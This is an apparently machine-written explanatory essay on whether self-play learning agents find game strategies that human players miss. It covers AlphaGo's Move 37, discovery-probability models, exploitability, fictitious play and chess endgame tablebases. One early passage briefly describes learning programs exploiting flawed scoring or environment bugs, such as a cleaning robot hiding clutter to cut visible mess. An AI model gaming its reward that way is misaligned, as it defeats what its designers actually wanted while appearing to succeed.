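# Can learning agents find game strategies that human players miss?

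## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Computer programs that learn games by trial and error now beat the best human players at chess, Go, poker and several video games, and some of them play in ways that experts had not considered. The best-known example is from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one) on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from an early age to play that move only on the third or fourth line, but Move 37, as it became known, helped AlphaGo win the game.

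People have played Go for thousands of years. If they could miss a strong move for that long, other games and systems of rules may also have strategies that nobody has found. The question is whether learning agents can find them, and why people did not. An agent can play millions of games, while a person has time for some thousands. Most of those follow what teachers and books recommend, so people might find a strong strategy only by accident after years. How accurate this account is depends on how much people and agents explore, what the agents overlook, and what counts as a discovery.

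### Strategies, equilibria and exploits

Game theorists use "strategy" to mean a complete plan for what to do in every situation a player may meet. Players use the word more loosely for a recognisable way of playing, such as attacking early. The strategy space is the set of all strategies that the rules allow. For a video game, "the rules" means the code as it runs, including any bugs.

These spaces are enormous. A toy game with ten situations and three options in each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete plans. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) quotes an estimate of roughly 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions for Go. A program that played twenty million games of 200 moves would meet some four billion of them, a negligible fraction. Coverage is the share of situations or kinds of strategy that a player or a population has tried. For Go, it is therefore informative only when it counts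 kinds of strategy. Any strong player, human or machine, has to generalise from the positions it has met to new ones.

The other terms are easiest to see in a small invented game. Two players choose a strategy at the same time. The numbers are the points that the player choosing the row wins and the opponent loses.

| Player's choice | against Rush | against Expand | against Defend | against Hidden |
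|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Expand | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Defend | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hidden | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose that at first players know only three strategies, Rush, Expand and Defend. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. For example, Defend is the best response to someone who always rushes. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by switching alone. In this game, it is an equilibrium for each player to choose among the three known strategies at random with equal probability. Every known strategy scores zero on average against a player who does this.

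Now suppose someone finds Hidden, which wins a full point per game against all three, from players who had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong. That point is their exploitability, the gain a best response makes beyond the value of the game under perfect play. The example is contrived, but the problem is general, because a community can be in equilibrium among the strategies it knows and be unable to tell from its own results that a better one exists.

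Hidden is also a dominant strategy in the game theorist's sense, because it does at least as well as every alternative whatever the opponent does. Players use "dominant" in a weaker sense, for a choice so strong that people rarely choose anything else. If few people had the reflexes to play Defend, Rush could take over everyday play without being dominant in the table. Complex games seldom have a dominant strategy in the strict sense. In chess, for example, most experts believe that perfect play ends in a draw, but a strategy that guarantees a draw may do worse than a trap against an opponent who falls for it.

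An exploit is a way of winning or scoring that the rules or code allow but the designer did not intend. The table doesn't show whether Hidden is an exploit, because that depends on what the designer intended. Move 37 was not an exploit, because players are meant to win at Go by placing stones well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, traces the exploits of learning programs to two overlapping faults. The scoring may not match what the designer wanted, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter hides things in the wrong cupboards. Or the environment may contain a bug or gap that lets the program skip the challenge.

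### How an agent learns by playing itself

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical score. The learner, called an agent, observes the situation, takes an action, and eventually receives a reward, such as plus one for a win. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. This is now usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. One complete run of the game is an episode. Over many episodes, training adjusts these numbers so that actions that led to high reward become more likely, without anyone having to tell the agent which moves are good.

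A learning agent also needs opponents. In self-play, it learns from games against current or past copies of itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is a clear example because its designers gave it the rules but no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this training loop.

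1. The network starts with random parameters, so its preferences among moves and its predictions of the result are worthless.
2. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs 800 simulated continuations, leaning towards moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has seldom visited. It then picks a move in proportion to how often the search visited it.
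3. The rules decide the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. Training shifts the network's prediction towards the actual result, and its move preferences towards those of the search.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Step 4 minimises a single quantity,

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The actual result is z and the predicted result is v. If the network predicts 0.2 and then loses (z = −1), the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The middle term grows as the network's move probabilities p differ more from the search's probabilities π, and the last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. The network improves because a search that looks ahead usually plays better than the network alone. The network is trained to match the search, and the next search then starts from a better network. For chess, training took 44 million games over nine hours on several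 thousand specialised chips.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains two features that matter for discovery. First, the designers add random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so the learner occasionally tries moves that its network rates poorly. Second, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the problems get harder at roughly the pace the learner can solve them.

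David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes the outcome as millions of "micro discoveries" that build on each other. So a strategy counts as found "by chance" here only if neither reasoning nor gradual improvement leads to it. Suppose a secret door in a video game opens after six exact button presses, with eight buttons to choose from. If nothing happens until the sixth press, a player faces 8⁶ = 262,144 possible sequences and can find the right one only by luck. If every correct press makes a click, the player needs at most 48 trials. This player also presses buttons at random, but does not find the door by chance, because the clicks guide each step. The same distinction applies to an agent. Where a game gives no such feedback, the agent also depends on luck, though it gets many more tries.

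### Four human limits

An agent may beat people because of any of several advantages. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways such a contest can be uneven, including differences in the information each side receives, the experience each has had, and fatigue and nerves. They conclude that no completely fair match is possible. For a question about discovery, why the agent won matters more than whether the match was fair, and we need to distinguish four human limits.

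The plainest difference between learning agents and human players is the number of games they play. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) puts Lee Sedol's lifetime total at around 50,000 games and AlphaGo's training at 100 million or more, about 2,000 times as many. This ratio overstates the difference in what each had learned. People also learn much from instruction and from watching others, and Lee still won one of his five games against AlphaGo.

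Speed and precision matter most in video games. In 2019, OpenAI Five, OpenAI's set of agents, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Critics of its 2018 matches had pointed out that the program could directly read the health and attack strength of every visible unit, while a human has to click on each one. People also complained that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, controlled many units at once too efficiently. AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa in private, but lost a live match to him after its developers made it move a camera around the map, as people must. One match is weak evidence, but it shows why a win alone cannot establish that an agent has a better strategy.

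People also plan less deeply than machines search, at least when a game is new. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people with a set of 121 board games, almost all unfamiliar to them. The model that best matched people's estimates of who would win searches one step ahead and simulates about six games. A model of expert play, which searches to a depth of about five, fitted worse. These results describe beginners, and even beginners can plan further than one step. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that people's initial plans in a set of puzzles matched the depth each puzzle required, from one step to eight. AlphaZero, for comparison, examined about 80,000 chess positions a second.

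Unlike the other limits, inherited habit affects which actions people try at all. Most of it is good advice that spares beginners from repeating centuries of mistakes. But it also creates a search bias, a tendency to try some kinds of action far more often than others, regardless of their worth. Agents can inherit habits too. AlphaGo, the program that played Move 37, began its training with 160,000 games between human experts and later moved away from human practice. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and, according to Plaat, outplayed it after three days and 4.9 million games.

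### Untried, dismissed or out of reach

Human players may not use a strong strategy because nobody has tried it, because people tried it and dismissed it, or because they know it but cannot carry it out. Only in the first case have they failed to discover it in the strict sense.

Poker provides a clear example of dismissal. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, would sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of 100 or 200 dollars. Every professional knew that such "overbets" were legal. Noam Brown, who led the project, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that many top players ignored them because bad players made them for no reason. Libratus valued this known move more accurately, overbetting in the right spots with the right balance of hands.

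Players can keep dismissing a strategy even after seeing evidence that it works. Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without talking, did very well as Germany by building fleets, although Germany is traditionally a land power. The expert player Markus Zijlstra suspects that people could raise their average results by copying this all-in approach. Zijlstra still does not play the full opening, and hates the idea of throwing away a game that might otherwise have gone well.

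An execution limit is a limit on speed, precision or memory that stops players from carrying out a strategy they already know. For example, Dota 2 players already know that interrupting an enemy's spell is worth doing, but OpenAI Five did it with timing that looked impossible for humans. This made it a stronger player but taught its opponents little about the game.

Untried strategies are hard to distinguish from dismissed ones because game records seldom include the ideas players rejected. Even Move 37 is difficult to classify, because Go players had a rule against fifth-line shoulder hits and so had in a sense dismissed that kind of move, whether or not anyone had considered it in a similar position. Experiments give clearer evidence because researchers can log every move that every participant makes.

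### One player and a community of players

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. Participants picked routes through a network of rewards in which the best strategy required accepting early losses. In the groups without machine players, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The 600 were divided into 15 populations of 40, in which each generation learned from the one before. The discovery rate was therefore 0.17% for individuals and about 7% for populations. Brinkmann and colleagues call discovery "exceedingly rare" under their time limits, rather than impossible.

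The individual rate affects whether a given player will ever find a strategy, while the community's rate affects whether one remains undiscovered after years of play. Compared with a whole community, an agent may have no advantage in the number of games played. The chess site Lichess had recorded 7.9 billion rated games of standard chess by the end of June 2026. Its users played 86 million of them that month, nearly twice as many as AlphaZero played in all its chess training.

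That comparison makes the community look somewhat better than it is. Many players learned the same openings from the same sources, so their games overlap heavily, and what one player notices reaches the others only if somebody shows it or writes it down. AlphaZero, by contrast, could use every game it played to train the same network. Still, a community needs only one lucky or stubborn member to find a strategy, as long as the others are watching.

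## Theory: how tries, habits and depth set the chance of discovery

Whether a player finds an unknown strategy depends on how many things the player tries and what kind. Brinkmann and colleagues use a small model of this in the simulation that accompanies their experiment. A player makes K tries. Each try is unusual with probability q, and an unusual try uncovers the better strategy with probability d.

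The simulation first draws the number of unusual tries, n, from a binomial distribution (the distribution of heads in K tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q). It then sets the chance of discovery to 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. Averaging over n gives a simpler expression. A single try succeeds with probability qd, so all K tries fail with probability (1 − qd)ᴷ, and

P(discovery) = 1 − (1 − qd)ᴷ.

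People in the simulation make 10 tries, of which 1% on average are unusual. Agents make up to 100,000 tries, and for unbiased agents, half of these are unusual. In the table, d is 0.001 and agents make 10,000 tries.

| Player | Tries (K) | Share unusual (q) | Unusual tries expected | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Person without the habit | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
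| Agent with the habit | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 9.5% |
| Agent without the habit | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 99.3% |

Neither change is enough alone. Dropping the habit multiplies the person's chance by about 50, but the chance is still only one in 200. An agent with human habits and a thousand times as many tries still fails nine times in ten. Since q cannot exceed 1, changing habits can raise the chance at most a hundredfold for a player whose q starts at 1%, whereas K has no upper limit. But if q is zero because nobody considers that kind of strategy, no number of tries will help.

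These numbers are illustrative. Brinkmann and colleagues chose q = 0.01 to study a strong bias, but the people in their experiment had a milder one: they took routes with three losses about a third as often as random play would. The model also uses the same d for people and machines, which understates the chance of discovery for people who think before they act. A person whose unusual tries succeed one time in ten (d = 0.1) has a 1% chance of discovery with K = 10 and q = 0.01. An agent with the same habits and d = 0.001 needs 1,000 tries to match that.

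### What a find needs in order to spread

A million people like the one in the first row would produce about 100 finders. These million people would make ten million tries in all, including 100,000 unusual ones, which is 20 times as many unusual tries as the unbiased agent makes. This assumes that their tries are independent, so players who share openings and teachers would produce fewer finders.

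A hundred finders are still 0.01% of the players, and each of them first has to notice that the new strategy is better. Suppose it wins 55% of games against equal opponents and the old one wins 50%. A player needs about 400 games before that difference reaches two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for telling a real effect from luck. One "try" in the model may therefore take hundreds of games, and a player who gives up after an afternoon of losses has not completed one.

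Other players then have to choose to copy the player who found the strategy. In the simulation, each newcomer samples some players from the previous generation and chooses one of them to copy, with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is that player's observed reward. A larger τ makes the choice depend less on reward. If one candidate averages 1 point and another 0.5, the newcomer is 148 times as likely to choose the better one when τ is 0.1, but only 3.5 times as likely when τ is 0.4. The newcomer then learns the strategy with probability λ.

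Suppose each newcomer looks at five earlier players and always copies one who knows the strategy, if there is one among them. While few players know it, each of them has about five followers, of whom 5λ learn it on average. With λ = 0.9, the number who know the strategy grows more than fourfold per generation, and most of the million players know it after six generations. With λ = 0.1, every two players who know it pass it on to one newcomer on average. New discoveries add another 100 players per generation, so the number who know the strategy settles at around 200. People in that community would rediscover the strategy in every generation, but hardly anyone else would hear of it.

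Luck also matters while few players know a strategy. If each player passes it on to 1.5 others on average, a strategy found by one player is lost about 42% of the time (assuming that the number of people each player passes it to follows a Poisson distribution). If 100 players find it separately, it is almost never lost. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise expect large populations to protect a discovery from chance loss. A discovery is more likely to be lost in a small club or a new game.

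### Depth and feedback

The value of d, taken as given so far, is often small because a strategy pays off only after a long sequence of correct steps, such as the six button presses that open the secret door. Ten steps with four options each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Without feedback, an agent may have to search all of them, but with a signal after every step it needs at most 40 tries. Even a single signal halfway through reduces the search to two stretches of 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences each.

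Without such signals, an agent that makes a thousand times as many tries as a human player can search sequences only about five steps longer. Habit also lowers the chance of discovery more in a deep search, because it affects every step. If a player picks the necessary option 5% of the time instead of 25%, the chance of picking correctly ten times in a row falls by a factor of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

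In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in chess. They trained a program solely to beat one fixed opponent, a version of AlphaZero that they had trained themselves. The program learned to beat the opponent when that opponent had trained for 50,000 steps, but not when it had trained for 100,000 or more. They attribute this to the attacker never winning a game against the stronger versions, which left it with nothing to learn from.

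Self-play largely avoids this difficulty because the opponent is about as strong as the learner. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain this with the Elo model, which chess federations use to convert a rating difference into a probability p of winning. A small improvement changes the win rate in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 between equals and about 0.001 for a player who loses 999 games in 1,000, so that player's learning signal is about 250 times weaker. AlphaZero's network also predicts the result at every move, which gives the learner feedback long before the game ends, although this feedback is only as good as the prediction.

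### Coverage and generalisation

No agent can make up for missing signals by visiting every state. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of roughly 10¹⁷² states for Go. This is close to 3³⁶¹, the number of ways to leave each of the 361 points empty or put a black or white stone on it. Only about 1.2% of these arrangements are legal. John Tromp's exact count from 2016, given in MathWorld's *Go*, is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰.

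Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 21 million games of Go. At 200 moves a game, and counting the simulated continuations, it examined at most 3.4 × 10¹² positions, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁸ of all legal positions. Faster hardware would still leave almost all of them unexamined. Even with one computer for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, each examining a trillion positions a second since the Big Bang, the share would be below 10⁻⁶⁰.

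Complete strategies are even more numerous. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, put the number of behaviourally distinct strategies for tic-tac-toe above 10⁵⁶⁷, although the game has only a few thousand positions. Children still learn to play it without losing, because nearly all of those strategies differ in ways that don't affect good play.

A neural network uses the same fact. It judges every position with one set of parameters, so an adjustment after one game also changes how it judges positions it has never met. If it learns that a certain group of stones in a corner cannot be saved, it can apply this to the many other boards with a similar corner. To become strong, a player therefore needs examples of every kind of situation that matters, but these can be a tiny fraction of all possible positions.

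Balduzzi and colleagues offer a way to count the kinds of strategy in a population. They have every agent play every other and record the results in a table. Two agents with identical rows count as one. More generally, an agent is redundant if a random mixture of other agents would get the same results. A population of a thousand programs may therefore contain only a handful of kinds. They deliberately ignore agents that merely "lose in new and surprising ways". Their method can only count strategies that are in the population. If the population contains only rock and paper, for example, rock will look useless because scissors, the one thing it beats, is missing from the table.

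Timbers and colleagues' experiments with Go show what happens when an agent has too few examples of one kind of position. Their attacker refused to pass until the board was almost full. Its opponent, another AlphaZero agent trained in-house, then passed too and lost when the score was counted, having predicted a win until the end. The researchers' best guess is that the opponent had seen such boards only at the start of its training, when play was still poor, and had since forgotten how they end. The opponent was otherwise strong and won every game against two established Go programs.

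Agents also have habits in what they try, but engineers can adjust them, for instance through the random noise in AlphaZero's search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a version in which this noise makes up a quarter of the network's initial preferences among moves. In a position with 35 legal moves, a move that the network rates at zero therefore gets a preference of about 0.7% on average, close to the 1% of the simulated humans, but the agent has millions of games in which to act on it. After the first 30 plies (moves by either player), the program always plays the move its search favours, so surprising moves are rarer later in the game. In 80% of its games, it also resigns once its expected score falls to 5%. This saves computing time, but the program seldom learns whether a position that looked lost really was.

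### Exploitability

An agent's results against familiar opponents do not reveal what it has missed. Exploitability measures this directly. As a formula, it is

exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)).

Here v* is the value of the game to the player using strategy π, and v(π, b(π)) is the payoff of π against its best response, b(π). For a pair of strategies, one for each side, Timbers and colleagues add the two gaps, call the sum NashConv, and halve it.

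In the invented game of Rush, Expand, Defend and Hidden, whose value is zero, a player who rushes half the time and splits the rest evenly between Expand and Defend loses an average of 0.25 points a game to an opponent who always defends. Defend is the best response among the three known strategies, so the player's exploitability appears to be 0.25. But the player loses an average of 1 point a game to Hidden, so the exploitability is actually 1. Estimating exploitability from the best response found so far gives only a lower bound, and a poor search for responses makes players look less exploitable than they are.

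An exact calculation has to go through the whole game. This is barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, a kind of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go. Timbers and colleagues therefore hold one player's strategy fixed and train a second agent against it. The fixed player is then part of the second agent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best response.

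The method was checked on Leduc poker, a miniature game in which an agent's weakness can be calculated exactly. After 100,000 episodes of standard training, one agent had a NashConv (a measure of this weakness) of 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random. The learned attacker found 93% of this weakness, while a nearly perfect player won only about 30% of what it could have won from the same agent. Equilibrium play protects a player from losses, but it is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a perfect player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. Training an agent against a particular target is therefore a better way to find exploits than training it to play perfectly.

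Exploitability is a coarse measure in games that end only in a win, a loss or a draw. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure sequence of moves is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

### What self-play guarantees

In its simplest form, self-play trains each new version of an agent to beat the previous one. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones. That assumption is false in the invented game. If the first version rushes, the second learns to defend, the third to expand, and the fourth to rush again. After three rounds of training, the agent has returned to its original strategy, even though every version wins all its games against the one before.

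One remedy is to train against all of the opponent's past play. In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to an equilibrium in every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Fictitious play would also find Hidden. Against Rush alone, Defend and Hidden both win a full point, so an agent has no reason to prefer either. Against an opponent who has played Rush once and Defend once, Hidden still averages a full point, but Defend averages only half a point.

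But this works only because the theorem assumes that each player can find the best response among all possible strategies, including untried ones. If the best response is a strategy nobody has thought of, finding it already means discovering it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a practical version, fictitious self-play, in which reinforcement learning searches for the response and a second learner imitates the average of past responses. Related theory allows the responses to be approximate. But a learner that never tries Hidden falls far short of the best response every time, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

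Even with perfect responses, convergence can take extremely long. In 1959 Karlin conjectured that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a ten-action game in which the rate is only t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that no fixed power of t works for all games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions in which the distance shrinks as t^(−1/k). Cutting the distance to a tenth then takes 10ᵏ times as many rounds, or a hundred million times as many in their 76-action game (k = 8). They designed these games to converge slowly, so convergence may be much faster in ordinary games.

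The guarantee is also limited to the average of all past play. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, notes that its convergence results have the same limit and don't establish whether current play converges. In rock-paper-scissors, a fictitious player's past choices approach one third of each option, but its next choice is usually a single option that an informed opponent can beat. An engineer who keeps only the latest version of an agent may therefore keep one that opponents can exploit.

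Outside zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, even the averages may fail to converge. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), the first counterexample was a game with three actions per player that Shapley published in 1964. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, plain self-play provably converges in two-player zero-sum games where both sides see everything, such as chess and Go, but can cycle in poker, where cards are hidden. The proof for chess and Go assumes an idealised learner. A real program, which has seen almost none of the positions, can stop improving well short of perfect play.

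A learning agent may stop at a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves even though a very different one would do better. Suppose a plan has three unusual moves, each of which loses a point on its own, but together they gain five. A learner that varies one move at a time will only lose points and return to its earlier strategy. If it tries each of the three moves independently 1% of the time, it will play the complete plan once in a million attempts on average. Here feedback at every step is worse than none, because it steers the learner away from the plan. Self-play doesn't necessarily help, since an opponent that overlooks the same plan won't punish the learner for missing it.

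### Do cycles shrink as players improve?

Plain self-play has nevertheless produced very strong players of chess and Go. To explain this, Czarnecki and colleagues picture a game as a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to play superbly or to lose to everybody, but many ways to be mediocre, so the top is widest in the middle. A learner that starts above the middle, or climbs past it, should then meet fewer and fewer cycles as it improves.

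"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Each strategy uses its early moves as a code to announce its own number and read its opponent's, then plays to win or to lose according to a prearranged table. The players can exchange at least 1,000 bits before the result is settled, which is enough to number all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No person would play like this, and the strategies are weak. The proof establishes that long cycles exist, but leaves open whether they become rare among the strongest strategies.

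The evidence for that claim comes from samples. Czarnecki and colleagues assembled about 1,000 programs for each of several board games, including some that tried to lose, by varying how far ahead a standard search looked and the random numbers it used. For Go, they had to use a 3×3 board. The results had the predicted shape, with the most cycling at middling strength. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) between people. Both findings concern strategies that somebody already plays or that a standard search produces.

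This shape affects how large a training population needs to be. Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into clusters. Strategies that make up an equilibrium of the whole game form the top cluster, those that make up an equilibrium of what remains form the next, and so on. They prove that if a training population contains every member of one cluster, any newcomer that beats the whole population must come from a higher one. In their simulated training runs, small populations cycled among weak strategies, and somewhat larger ones got stuck cycling among better but still inferior ones. Above a critical size, which differed from game to game, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. Nobody can calculate that size in advance for a large game, because that would require going through the entire game.

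The samples also leave out an important kind of strategy, one designed to beat a particular strong opponent. Wang and colleagues later trained such an agent, which beats a superhuman Go program but loses to amateurs. These results form a cycle that runs from near the top of the spinning top to far below it.

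## Exhaustive search: what complete solutions show that experts missed

We can be sure that a sample of strategies leaves nothing out only if every position that matters has been solved. Computers have done this for a few whole games and for chess positions with few pieces. Chess endgames are the most useful case because experts published verdicts on them for centuries before anyone could check them.

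### How a computer builds an endgame table

An endgame table, or tablebase, lists every position with a given set of pieces, along with the result of perfect play and the number of moves a win takes. A computer builds it by working backwards from checkmate, a method the mathematician Richard Bellman proposed for chess and checkers in 1965.

1. The computer lists every placement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Without pawns, turning or reflecting the board changes nothing, so it needs to consider only ten squares for the black king. That leaves at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 placements.
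2. It marks every position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. It takes back one White move from each of these, and marks the resulting positions as wins for White in one move.
4. It looks for positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a marked win for White, and marks those as lost for Black.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, getting further from checkmate each time, until a round adds nothing new.
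6. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

For example, suppose White's king is on c6 and queen on h7, Black's king is on c8, and it is Black's move. Black can only go to b8 or d8, and the queen then gives mate on b7 or d7. Step 3 has marked both positions, so step 4 marks this one as lost. In the next round, the same position with White's king on c5 and White to move becomes a win in two.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the computer has to build the smaller tables first. The search covers every position, and human habits don't influence the result because the computer never chooses which moves to try. The drawback is the large number of positions. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) reports on six-piece endings, which have up to 10 × 64⁵, or about 11 billion, placements without pawns. On a machine with some 65,000 processors, each step back took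 two to three minutes. At that rate, the longest win Stiller found, 243 moves, took between 7 and 12 hours to find.

### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz wrote that a king and two bishops usually beat a king and knight, but not if the defender reaches a certain set-up near a corner. Chess players call such a set-up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break. Every authority since then had agreed, according to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in the endgame magazine *EG*. In 1972, the magazine's editor, John Roycroft, found that the bishops can force the defender out of that corner, but it seemed to him that the defender could set up the same fortress in another one.

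Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, later asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to examine with his chess computer, Belle. Roycroft had no doubt it should be this one. The computation showed in 1983 that the bishops win from every position, including the fortress, apart from some exceptional short draws. In the longest win, capturing the knight takes 66 moves.

Roycroft divided that longest win into five phases. White spends 11 or 12 moves freeing two badly placed bishops, and over the next 14 or 15 Black heads for the fortress. White then drives Black out with a manoeuvre similar to the one Roycroft had published. The next 23 or so moves were in no book, and Roycroft found them marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery" as the black king repeatedly tries and fails to rebuild the fortress. White wins the knight in the last dozen moves.

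Experts knew that the bishops were usually stronger, and one of them had broken the fortress eleven years earlier and suggested where to look. But they did not know the fourth phase of the win, a long stretch with no visible sign of progress. They also had little practice, because the ending is rare. It did occur in the 1961 world championship match, in a game that Mikhail Tal won with the bishops against Mikhail Botvinnik.

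### The fifty-move rule

The 66-move win may be only a draw under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rule goes back to Ruy López's book of 1561 and is meant to stop people from playing on forever in positions they cannot win.

Human analysts had already found exceptions to the fifty-move rule. Alfred Crosskill argued in 1864 that rook and bishop against rook can take more than fifty moves to win, and Thompson's computations later confirmed it. The international chess federation, FIDE, therefore allowed extra moves in certain endings for much of the twentieth century. After Thompson's results, it set the limit at 75 moves for six types of ending, including two bishops against a knight. But computers kept finding longer wins, and in 1992 FIDE went back to fifty moves for all endings.

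In a tournament today, the defender can therefore draw the 66-move position by claiming in time. Kling and Horwitz were wrong about the ending in pure chess, but some of the positions they thought drawn may be draws under tournament rules. In correspondence chess, by contrast, players have been able since 2014 to claim a win based on the tables, however many moves it would take.

### How often were the experts right?

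Some other old verdicts have proved more accurate, and others less. The last column of this table counts the moves until the winning side makes a decisive capture or gives checkmate.

| Ending | Human verdict | Computed result | Longest win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bishops v knight | Defender can hold a fortress (Kling and Horwitz, 1851) | Win | 66 |
| Queen v two bishops | Draw (Salvio, 1634; Lolli, 1763) | Usually a win | 71 |
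| Rook and bishop v two knights | Win (Amelung, 1900s); doubted by Euwe, 1940 | Usually a win | 223 |
| Two bishops and knight v rook | Win (Staunton, 1847) | Usually a win | 68 |
| Bishop and two knights v rook | Draw (Staunton, 1847) | Usually a draw | 49 |

All the clear mistakes here were wins that experts took for draws. This would be expected if people judge an ending by whether anyone manages to win it, since a win that takes 70 accurate moves looks like a draw in practice. Reuben Fine's standard manual of 1941 reinforced the error with the rule of thumb that, in endings without pawns, a player generally needs to be at least a rook ahead to win. A rook counts as five points on the usual scale, but two bishops can beat a knight with a lead of only three points, and a rook and bishop can beat two knights with a lead of only two. The 2003 edition still contained the rule, twenty years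 after Thompson's result.

Experts have also mistaken drawn endings for wins. The grandmaster John Nunn pointed out in 2005 that a queen and two pawns on the g- and h-files usually cannot beat a lone queen if the defending king is well placed.

In the third row of the table, the right answer was in print for decades, but the leading authority rejected it. Friedrich Amelung, who edited the chess column of a Riga newspaper, considered the defence with two knights hopeless. In 1908 he set his readers a prize problem on the ending, but he died the next year. Max Euwe, a former world champion, wrote in 1940 that Amelung's assessment seemed to be untrue. In the tables, the rook and bishop win in about 95% of positions. Stiller could find only one copy of the newspaper, in the National Library of Latvia. Some of Amelung's analysis appears to be lost, so it is hard to know how much he had worked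 out and how much was good judgement.

These five endings are a biased sample, because overturned verdicts attract more attention than confirmed ones. Endgame theory as a whole has been fairly stable, and the tables have seldom changed the verdict on a major textbook position. Human analysis was also correct about the ending of bishop and two knights against rook that arose between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov in 1991. Kasparov, who had the rook, was at first unsure whether he could draw, but he did, and Stiller's program later proved that Karpov could not have forced a win.

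### Wins that nobody can explain

In 2006, Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece position in which queen and knight need 517 moves against rook, bishop and knight before the first decisive capture. In 2012, researchers at Moscow State University found the seven-piece record for moves to checkmate, which is 549. Both wins far exceed what the fifty-move rule permits.

When experts explain a win, they name intermediate goals, such as driving the king to the edge of the board. Roycroft could do this for most of the 66-move win. For most of a 500-move win, no one can name a goal, and the only visible sign of progress is the number in the table falling by one with each move. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of Stiller's long wins that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

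A player who cannot see the reason for a move also cannot work it out during a game. Even a player who preserved the win on 99% of moves would complete a 517-move win without an error only about once in 180 attempts (0.99⁵¹⁷ ≈ 0.0055). The tables have thus revealed winning strategies that human players still cannot reliably carry out.

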